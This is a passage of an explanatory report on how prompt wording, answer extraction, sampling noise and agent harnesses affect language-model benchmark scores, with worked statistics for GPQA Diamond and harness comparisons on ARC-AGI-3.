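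Some of the largest losses look like the artifact that Hua and colleagues describe. *Brittlebench* uses a program rather than a judge to extract each answer from a tag that the system message tells the model to write. With quotation marks and worked examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, well below chance, so many of its replies probably had no usable tag. Padding also cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65% to 20% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Even 65% is suspiciously low for such a model, so extraction may be partly to blame there too.

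On the programming benchmark HumanEval, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37% to 1% because the model copied broken words from the prompt into its code, which then failed to run. A more forgiving rule for extracting answers would not fix these failures.

*Brittlebench* also measures brittleness, the share of the variance in right and wrong answers that comes from changes to the prompt rather than from differences between items:

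```
Var(Y) = Var_items( mean of Y over prompts ) + Mean_items( variance of Y over prompts )
brittleness = second term / Var(Y)
```

*Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This share, the brittleness, can be high even when the spread is zero. For example, two models could both score 50% with each of ten prompts. If one always gets the same half of the items right, its brittleness is 0. If the other gets each item right with five prompts and wrong with the other five, and which five varies by item, its brittleness is 100%. Romanou and colleagues put the share at roughly half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so some of the measured brittleness is randomness in the output.

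These figures and Sadrieh's results both agree with the students' marks in *Flaw or Artifact?*. In tests of four fine-tuned models with differently worded prompts, 54% of the variability on individual items came from the combination of wording and item. A template that helps on one question often hurts on another. An average over many items can therefore be stable even when a score on a small benchmark, or the answer to a single question, changes with the wording.

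### Attempts to make models robust

Seleznyov and colleagues' main purpose was to compare methods for reducing format sensitivity. The most successful was Batch Calibration, which corrects a model's general preference for certain answers. For each possible answer, it takes the average log-probability over a batch of items and subtracts it from the value for the current item:

```
choice for item i = the answer y with the largest  log p(y | item i) − mean over batch of log p(y | item j)
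```

If a format makes the model favor "yes" on every item, the average for "yes" goes up, and subtracting that average cancels the bias. Batch Calibration raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly reduced the spread for six. This suggests that formatting often works by shifting a model toward particular answers, which would also explain the 4.3% score in the FormatSpread experiment. However, the method relies on the answers being fairly balanced, and its performance fell more than that of the other methods when 90% of the items in a task had the same correct answer.

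Averaging the probabilities from several formats reduced the spread for four of the eight models, but one bad format could lower the average. Fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy considerably but reduced the spread for only one model. Sadrieh found much the same for most training methods. In ordinary training, different wordings of a prompt often push a model's parameters in opposite directions, so the updates partly cancel. The one exception was a method that resolves these conflicts before each update. It nearly halved the variance on individual items in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

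Other methods need no access to the model's internals. Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*, write each worked example in a different style, and they report less sensitivity and higher accuracy. Seleznyov and colleagues let a model answer in several formats and take a majority vote. They tried this on two models that were near the frontier in early 2025, using ten tasks:

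| Model | Average spread, one format at a time | Average spread, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Sensitivity to format depends more on a model's capability than on its size alone. LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points in 2023, more than twice that of GPT-3.5, even though Sclar and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 by the less stable method. Large format effects are now mostly a problem for small open models, especially when their generated answers are scored by exact match or when a general preference for one answer can determine their score on a classification task. With a suitable scoring rule, stronger models' scores usually change by only a few points. On some single tasks, however, the spread for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 still reached 8 to 10 points, so a lead of two or three points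 on one task could depend on the prompt format.

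## Four templates for GPQA Diamond: telling prompt effects from noise

Scores can move by a few points even when the prompt stays the same. A model that samples its output may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, and a different set of equally hard questions would give a different score. An evaluator who gets different scores from two prompts therefore has to check whether chance could explain the gap.

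Prompt effects are hard to tell from noise on GPQA Diamond because it has only 198 questions. They cover biology, physics and chemistry, and each has four answer options. Rein and colleagues, who created the benchmark, found that people with PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled non-experts got 34%, even with free use of the web and more than 30 minutes per question on average. Models have since passed the experts. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

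### Four versions of one test

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, compared the GPQA Diamond templates in four common code libraries. All four templates use the same questions and answer options.

| Library | Request to reason | Answer format | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness | "Let's think step by step" | not specified | none | 0 |
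| simple-evals (OpenAI) | "Think step by step before answering" | "Answer:" and a letter on the last line | depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | none | one of the four letters | none | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | none | "Answer:" and a letter on the last line | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

OpenAI maintains two of these libraries, which differ in every column. The openbench template is the simple-evals template without the sentence about thinking step by step. Within simple-evals, the system message varies by model. GPT models up to GPT-4.1 receive "You are a helpful assistant.", Claude 3 Opus receives a much longer text, and reasoning models receive no system message.

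The answer format can greatly affect weak models' scores. Epoch AI's own evaluations give no credit for a reply without "Answer:" and a letter. Yi-34B-Chat and two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models scored 13% to 15% under this rule, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often ignored the format.

Epoch AI tested how much these choices matter for a newer model by running gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, with different prompts and temperatures at high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI found that the differences were not statistically significant and that scores varied about as much when it repeated a single setup. It concluded that the prompt typically has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks like this one, though it found that the harness had a large effect in coding tasks.

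### How far chance can move a score

The standard error of a score measures how much the score would typically vary if the evaluator drew new questions and ran the test again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas. For *n* questions marked right or wrong and a score of *p*, the standard error is:

```
SE = √( p · (1 − p) / n )
```

For a score of 77% on 198 questions, the standard error is 3.0 points. The squared standard errors of two independent runs add, so the gap between them has a standard error of √(3.0² + 3.0²), or 4.2 points. A 6-point gap is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. By the usual convention, a gap is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 8.3 points here. Chance alone would produce a gap of 6 points or more about 16% of the time.

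The 74% and 80% figures are also the lowest and highest of several averages. Even among four independent runs of the same setup, the expected gap between the best and the worst is about 6 points.

The gap is not statistically significant, but the template could still have an effect. On these assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +14 points, so the data fit a 10-point effect as well as they fit no effect. If one template raised the score by 6 points, a comparison of two single runs would detect this only about 30% of the time. The similar variation between repeats is better evidence that the prompt matters little for gpt-oss, but that variation could still hide an effect of two or three points.

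### Comparing question by question

The calculation above treats the two runs as if they used different questions, but every setup used the same 198. An unusually hard set would therefore lower all the scores together. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the two runs' scores on each question and so removes much of this shared variation.

Questions that both templates get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the gap. If the model answers *b* questions correctly only with template 1 and *c* questions only with template 2, then:

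```
gap = (b − c) / n
SE  = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n
```

Suppose a model answers 158 questions correctly (80%) with template 1 and 146 (74%) with template 2. The counts below are invented, and the gap is 6.1 points in every row.

| Right only with template 1 | Right only with template 2 | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | 2.0 points | 3.1 |
| 21 | 9 | 2.7 points | 2.2 |
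| 36 | 24 | 3.9 points | 1.6 |

Readers therefore cannot tell from two average scores alone whether the evidence for a prompt effect is strong or weak, because that also depends on how often the templates disagree.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb, based on many thousands of model pairs, that the paired standard error of a gap between two scores is usually close to the standard error of a single score. For gpt-oss that would be 3.0 points, which puts a 6-point gap right at the threshold of significance. However, the rule comes from pairs of different models and may not hold for one model with two prompts.

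Running each question several times also makes smaller gaps detectable. In one of Miller's examples, two models each answer 198 questions once, and the smallest gap the test would detect 80% of the time is about 13 points. With ten answers per question, it falls to about 7.5 points. Wang found that in paired comparisons, variation between runs is usually larger than variation between questions, so repeats are often worthwhile.

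*Scientific Agents* (2026) tested system messages written for particular professions on 280 questions from SuperGPQA, another science-heavy benchmark. Scores changed from the baseline by +1.8 points in the first run, 0.0 in the next and +0.4 in the last. An evaluator who stopped after the first run could have reported a small benefit that the later runs did not support.

Lowering the temperature reduces the variation between runs, but it doesn't replace repeats because it can increase the variation between questions. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly at a higher temperature, it will always get it right at temperature 0, and if it has a 40% chance, it will always get it wrong. In Miller's example, moving to temperature 0 triples the variance between questions, which no number of repeats can reduce. The Harness's default temperature of 0 can therefore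 make GPQA scores look steadier without making them more precise.

### One hundred answers to every question

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School, 2025) used far more repeats, running all 198 questions 100 times with each of four prompts at temperature 0. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two 2024 models that do not reason at length before answering. The baseline prompt told the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is...". A second prompt omitted this request, and the other two opened with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question".

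Meincke and colleagues set three thresholds for passing a question instead of averaging the marks: the model had to answer correctly in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. The effect of the format request depended heavily on the threshold. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost without the request.

| Model | All 100 right | At least 90 | At least 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
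| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.1 | 10.1 | −1.5 |

Both losses at the strictest threshold are significant, but the two differences at the loosest threshold are not. The format request seems to have made correct answers more consistent without changing which answer the models usually gave.

The strictest threshold also magnifies small differences. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question has a 37% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰), while a model that is right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. A single reply that the extraction rule cannot parse fails the question, so part of the loss may be the scoring artifact that Hua and colleagues describe.

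The threshold also affected whether the models beat random guessing. With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o scored 5.1 points above a 25% guessing rate at the strictest threshold, which was not significant, and 21.7 points above it at the loosest, which was. Meincke and colleagues conclude that neither model significantly outperformed random guessing at strict thresholds. But 25% is too high a baseline at those thresholds. A program that guessed afresh each time would almost never get a question right 100 times in a row, so it would score close to zero. Only a program that guessed once per question and repeated that guess would score 25%.

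"Please" and "I order" gave GPT-4o similar overall scores at every threshold, but very different scores on some questions. "Please" raised accuracy by 61 points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. Meincke and colleagues list the 20 largest differences without correcting for the number of questions they compared. After a Bonferroni correction for 198 comparisons, 17 of the 20 would still be significant. These effects are unlikely to be noise, but they largely cancel out in the overall score.

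Even 100 runs per question did not clearly distinguish GPT-4o from GPT-4o mini. With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o led by 6.6 points at the loosest threshold, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 14.6. Repeating each question removes nearly all the variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from having only 198 questions.

### Variation between questions and between runs

How much repeats help depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. *Generalized accuracy* is performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included.

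They estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which they tested on 22 language models and three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. In its simplest form, such a model gives the probability *p_i* of a correct answer to question *i* as:

```
log( p_i / (1 − p_i) ) = θ + b_i
```

Here *θ* is the language model's ability, and *b_i* is how easy question *i* is compared with the average. The analysis treats the *b_i* as "random effects", meaning draws from a normal distribution. If *θ* = 1.2, the language model has a 77% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty and a 31% chance of correctly answering a hard one with *b_i* = −2.

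The variance of the individual marks then splits into a part between questions and a part within them. The brittleness measure of Romanou and colleagues makes the same split, but with changed prompts instead of repeated runs. The within-question part is inconsistency between runs. Adding repeats reduces its contribution to the standard error, but not that of the between-question part. The table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for two hypothetical models that both score 77% on 198 questions. The steady model always gives the same answer to a question, and the erratic model has a 77% chance of answering each question correctly.

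| Model | Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | Benchmark accuracy, 16 runs | Generalized accuracy, 1 run | Generalized accuracy, 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Erratic | 3.0 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

Real tasks differ in the same way. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One was solving word problems about simple tables, and the other was judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the word problems, the models answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more from one question to another.

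The distinction affects how to read Epoch AI's check of published GPQA Diamond scores. For eight leading models, no published score differed significantly from Epoch AI's own, and the largest gap was 2.8 points. The test used Epoch AI's standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points. Epoch AI ran most models 16 times, which would bring the variation between runs below one point, so these errors must mostly reflect the choice of questions. That choice cannot explain a gap between two scores on the same 198 questions, so the test was poorly suited to finding small effects of prompts or settings, though it could still find large ones. Anthropic had reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes that gap to different evaluation settings but could not determine which ones.

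### Adding a term for the prompt

The split between questions and runs has no separate place for the prompt. If every run uses one template, its effect becomes part of the estimated ability *θ*. If the template changes from run to run, its effect looks like inconsistency. An evaluator who has run several templates can add two terms:

```
log( p_it / (1 − p_it) ) = θ + b_i + τ_t + d_it
```

Here *τ_t* is the general effect of template *t*, and *d_it* is its extra effect on question *i*. In the Wharton results for "Please" and "I order", *τ* would be close to zero and some values of *d* would be very large.

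The template effects can be fixed, with a separate estimate for each choice. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) takes this approach for questions about images, and estimates that changing the option labels from lowercase to uppercase letters raises accuracy by 6 points. Alternatively, the evaluator can treat templates as random draws from all the reasonable ones. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, does this with a linear model. Leaving out terms for temperature and for differences between models, the variance of an average score over *N* questions, *V* templates and *R* runs is:

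```
Var(score) = σ²_question/N + σ²_template/V + σ²_interaction/(N·V) + σ²_run/(N·V·R)
```

As with a fixed set of worked examples, testing more questions does not shrink the template term.

On MMLU, Messing found that the prompt terms accounted for only 2.7% of this variance, and accuracy across four templates ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. Romanou and colleagues attribute over half the variance on both MMLU and GPQA to changes in the prompt. But their figure is a share of the variance in individual marks, while Messing's is a share of the uncertainty in the average score, where effects on single questions mostly cancel out.

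Messing's low figure also depends on which templates count as equivalent. A fifth template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were so long that they got cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded that template because the method requires all templates to keep the same answer format, level of reasoning and scoring rule.

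The four GPQA templates do not meet that requirement, because two of them ask for reasoning and the answer formats differ. Estimating a fixed effect for each of those choices would be better than treating the templates as four random wordings of one test. Four templates would also be too few to estimate a random effect. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) simulated ratings from language models with four prompts and estimated the variance between prompts at 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings, after two experts have checked them for equivalence.

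## Two harnesses, two scores: ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

A GPQA Diamond question takes one prompt and one reply. In a longer task, such as fixing a bug or playing a game, the model acts, receives the result and acts again, sometimes hundreds of times. Each action needs a new call to the model, and nothing carries over from earlier calls unless the new prompt includes it.

Evaluators call the software that builds these prompts a harness, or scaffold. At step *k* it assembles:

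```
prompt_k = instructions + kept(steps 1 to k−1) + current observation
```

The choice of what goes into *kept* is part of prompt design, like the choice of worked examples, except that the harness applies it again at every step. The harness can keep every observation, action and line of reasoning only until the text is too long for the model, and then it has to delete or shorten something. It also sets conditions outside the prompt. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) lists the tools, time and token budgets, retry rules and treatment of crashes, and points out that any of them can change a score without a change to the model.

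### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 shows how large these effects can be, because its organizers have tested the same models with two harnesses. ARC Prize, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, launched the benchmark, a set of turn-based puzzle games, in March 2026. At each step, the model receives a 64×64 grid of numbers representing colors and a list of legal actions, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. It has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

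The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. A model scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. Most people would score well below that, since half of those who finish a level need more actions than the median and some never finish. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

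ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and a semi-private set of 55, which ARC Prize shows only to companies that agree not to retain the data. ARC Prize's verified scores for leading models come from the semi-private set. With the same harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, even though ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the public games as harder. A score on one set therefore can't substitute for a score on the other.

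### Two settings and 25 points

The score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI's researchers because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before each visible reply. ARC Prize's harness deleted that reasoning after every action, so the next prompt contained past moves and the model's brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, a method called rolling truncation. A 64×64 grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 grids, even at one character per cell. A game can last far longer than that, since a note that ARC Prize later published from another model's run dates from frame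 708.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its API that it also uses in its products. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The second, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary.

| What the next prompt contains | ARC Prize's harness, July 2026 | OpenAI's setup |
|---|---|---|
| Recent grids and actions | yes | yes |
| The model's visible notes | yes | yes |
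| Private reasoning from earlier steps | no | yes |
| Older steps, once the history is too long | nothing | a summary |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output tokens fell to about a sixth. OpenAI says the model no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each move, so it reasoned less per move and followed more coherent strategies. That explanation fits both results, but OpenAI gives a score only for the two settings together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

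The experiment compares one model with itself on one set of games. It is much weaker evidence of how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with Claude Opus 5, which had set the record of 30.2% five days earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* put the two scores side by side, but they came from different harnesses, games and reasoning effort levels. OpenAI used its own harness and the public games, with maximum reasoning effort. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), ARC Prize used its own harness and the semi-private games, with high effort, the only level it tested because time was short.

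A reader also can't correct for the difference in games. If OpenAI's settings raised the semi-private score by the same factor as the public one, GPT-5.6 Sol would get about 22%, well below Opus 5. If they added the same 25 points, it would get about 33%, above Opus 5. Opus 5 might also have scored higher with different software. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, The Decoder expected it to do so inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

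### GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels

In September, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features of the model's developer, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost at every level of reasoning effort:

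| Effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

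The harness effect ranges from 36 to 80 points, and the effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. The best and worst effort levels are 45 points apart with the Standard harness but only three points apart with the Provider Adapter, although scores that close to 100% leave little room for a difference. Evaluators who used only one harness would therefore reach very different conclusions about how much reasoning effort matters in these games, depending on which one they used.

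The two lowest rows look odd because, with the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high with reasoning switched off as it did at low effort. Each ARC Prize score comes from a single run, but the gap is equivalent to nearly ten of the 55 games, which seems too large to attribute to chance. With reasoning switched off, the model may work through the game in its visible reply, where the harness can preserve the result. At low effort, it would do some of that work in private reasoning, which the harness would delete. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation.

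The Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less than the Standard harness at every level, although higher scores usually cost more. On the games that GPT-6 Astra solved with both harnesses, including public ones, ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. Any spending limit is therefore also part of the test conditions. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve runs exceeded that. Enforcing the cap would have cut the Standard runs off earlier in the games, because they cost 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* had announced a hard limit per game after an earlier model went over budget.

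### Mixed columns

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That figure, the best of the twelve, soon circulated next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning that the harnesses differed. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, so the newer model still leads, but by 55 points instead of 92.

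Mixing up scores from the two harnesses can change which of two close competitors leads. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results with both harnesses for newer models, but only a Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists that model at 97.7% without naming the harness. The model's Standard score is much lower, so the 97.7% presumably comes from the Provider Adapter.

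| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Argon by 31 points with the Standard harness and by a fraction of a point with the Provider Adapter. A table that compared Argon's Provider Adapter score with Fable's Standard score would show Argon ahead by 16 points, but only because it mixed harnesses.

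The ranking of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra depends on which harness both models use. Fable leads by 10.9 points with the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2.3 with the Provider Adapter. The 2.3-point lead is weak evidence, because failing one of the 55 games lowers a score by up to 1.8 points, and GPT-6 Astra's own Provider Adapter scores varied by more than 2.3 points between effort levels. Scores are also capped at the human baseline, so using fewer actions than the baseline doesn't raise them. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used 52% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average. Two models that both beat the baseline on every level would score 100%, even if one needed half as many actions as the other.

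Readers can make the same mistake with ARC Prize's own list of results, which gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. It lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, a gap of 67 points. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap is about 20 points.

### The case for each harness

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, allowing "an apples-to-apples comparison across providers". ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. Recent results suggest that this is reasonable, since a model can do well without having its private reasoning preserved. Scores with the Standard harness rose from about 0.5% at the launch in March to 81.2% for Fable 5.2 in November.

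GPT-6 Astra developed a compact shorthand for the games in its notes. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" records a sequence of planned changes to two colored mechanisms. ARC Prize found its notes more precise and denser than those of other models.

This also points to a weakness in the Standard harness, which tests note-taking along with puzzle-solving. All four models in the table above complete nearly everything at human efficiency when their reasoning stays in the prompt. The 31-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Argon may therefore mostly reflect how well each model works from its own notes. It could also reflect a difference in puzzle-solving that the Provider Adapter scores don't show because they are all close to 100%. As with the letter-string analogies that Lewis and Mitchell tested, people can accept the scores and still disagree about whether the extra demand,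 here note-taking, is part of the capability.

The comparison with people also complicates ARC Prize's case. Its policy is to use the same procedure for all test-takers, human or AI. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, which is a good reason to withhold tools from the models, but they did remember their thinking from one move to the next.

OpenAI bases its case on how people use its models. It trains them with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. A harness that deletes this reasoning tests the model under conditions that it was not trained for and that users of those products never encounter. Mai and Liang ran into a similar problem when Claude 3 answered HELM's standard MMLU prompt in full sentences. The same interface can suit one model better than another. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC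 Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If it had, the July comparison was uneven despite the common harness.

The standard setup has also changed over time. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, it reworded the default system prompt to explicitly invite the model to carry notes forward. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Unless ARC Prize reran these two older models, their scores come from a prompt without that invitation.

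The Provider Adapter has the opposite drawback. Each company designs its own memory features, so a score gap between two companies' models could come from the models or from those features. OpenAI's interface also stores the model's private reasoning and puts it back into the prompt without showing it to the evaluator, so ARC Prize cannot publish everything the model received.

### General settings and purpose-built harnesses

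Evaluators who allow any help with memory must decide how much to allow. In reply to OpenAI's July results, Chollet based this decision on what the software was made for. He ruled out harnesses that are built specifically for the benchmark or that give the model information about its format. He accepted general-purpose settings not developed for ARC-AGI-3 that every user of the interface can switch on. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

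The harness that Zeng and colleagues built is clearly on the forbidden side. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. They report 99% on the public set with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. They reran any game that scored below 80, with Fable 5 in place of Opus 4.8 or with more reasoning effort for GPT-5.6 Sol, and kept the better of the two scores, so reruns could only raise scores. Still, rerunning weak games can't explain most of GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 13.3% to 95%.

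Other systems are harder to classify as general-purpose or benchmark-specific. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's 2026 competition that runs on Codex, which is general-purpose software. Its agents record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remain when the prompt is cleared. Keeping files is also a general technique, but Frieder designed this way of using them for the competition. The entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics card. That score isn't comparable with Fable 5.2's 81.2% because the competition has its own test conditions and allows systems built for the benchmark.

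ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code. The model wrote separate tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted how patrols would move. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare it with the human results.

Anyone applying Chollet's test can check whether a setting is open to all users, but the developer's intent in building it is harder to verify. OpenAI's two settings meet both criteria because OpenAI already used them in its products, even though it turned them on for ARC-AGI-3 only after studying why its model had failed.

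ARC Prize has decided to report results from both harnesses, separately and with labels, because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under one interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Having both scores is more useful to readers than having either alone, but only if others include the label when they copy the number.

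### Harness effects on other agent benchmarks

A gap of 80 points is unusual. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems and grades a model by running tests on its code. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold on this benchmark changed the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, both 2025 models. Epoch still considers the scaffold the largest influence on overall performance on the benchmark, and finds that weaker models depend on it more.

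The effect is probably smaller in programming tasks because the code preserves the model's work. A model that loses its earlier reasoning can reread the code, including its own edits, and run the tests again. In ARC-AGI-3, the grid shows the current state of the game but not what the model has learned about the rules, so the model loses that knowledge if the harness deletes its earlier reasoning.

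The choice of programming interface can also affect a score. Many evaluators save work by using one common type of interface, originally OpenAI's, for every model. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that its newer interface, which can retain reasoning, improved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference between its own interface and the common one on tau-bench, where the model talks to a simulated user. Both companies have an interest in evaluators using their interfaces, but their figures agree with the direction of ARC Prize's results.

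Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to measure the best that current systems can do. It objects to customizing the harness for each model because the evaluator may end up optimizing for the test. Tuning prompts to each model carries the same risk.

Companies' launch tables often follow neither approach. Marie examined four announcements from one week in September 2026 and found that they combined the companies' own runs with scores copied from rivals and public leaderboards. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's and Google's tables, but 68.3% in Meta's. Google had copied its figure from Anthropic, so its table does not independently confirm the score.

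The tables disagreed even more on AutomationBench, another test of agents:

| Source of the scores | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26.9% | 19.6% | 7.3 |
| Meta | 50.3% | 46.7% | 3.6 |

Opus 5 leads in both tables, and its lead is twice as large in Anthropic's as in Meta's. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score in Meta's table is almost 20 points higher than Opus 5's score in Anthropic's. Marie suspects the tables differ in benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring, but the announcements do not include enough detail to tell which.

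## Scoring over many prompts: the multi-prompt proposal

Much of the trouble in the cases so far arises because evaluators pick one prompt and report one score. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluators should instead test each model with many versions of the prompt and summarize the results. They vary the instruction and keep the test items the same. At the time, collections such as BIG-bench and HELM used a single instruction per task.

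### Rankings across thousands of paraphrases

The study covers 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances. Sixteen of the models are open models with at most 15 billion parameters. The other four are from OpenAI, and the study tested them on a smaller scale. All 20 models are long out of date. Ten tasks come from LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter. The rest come from BIG-bench Hard and BIG-bench Lite, two selections of BIG-bench tasks.

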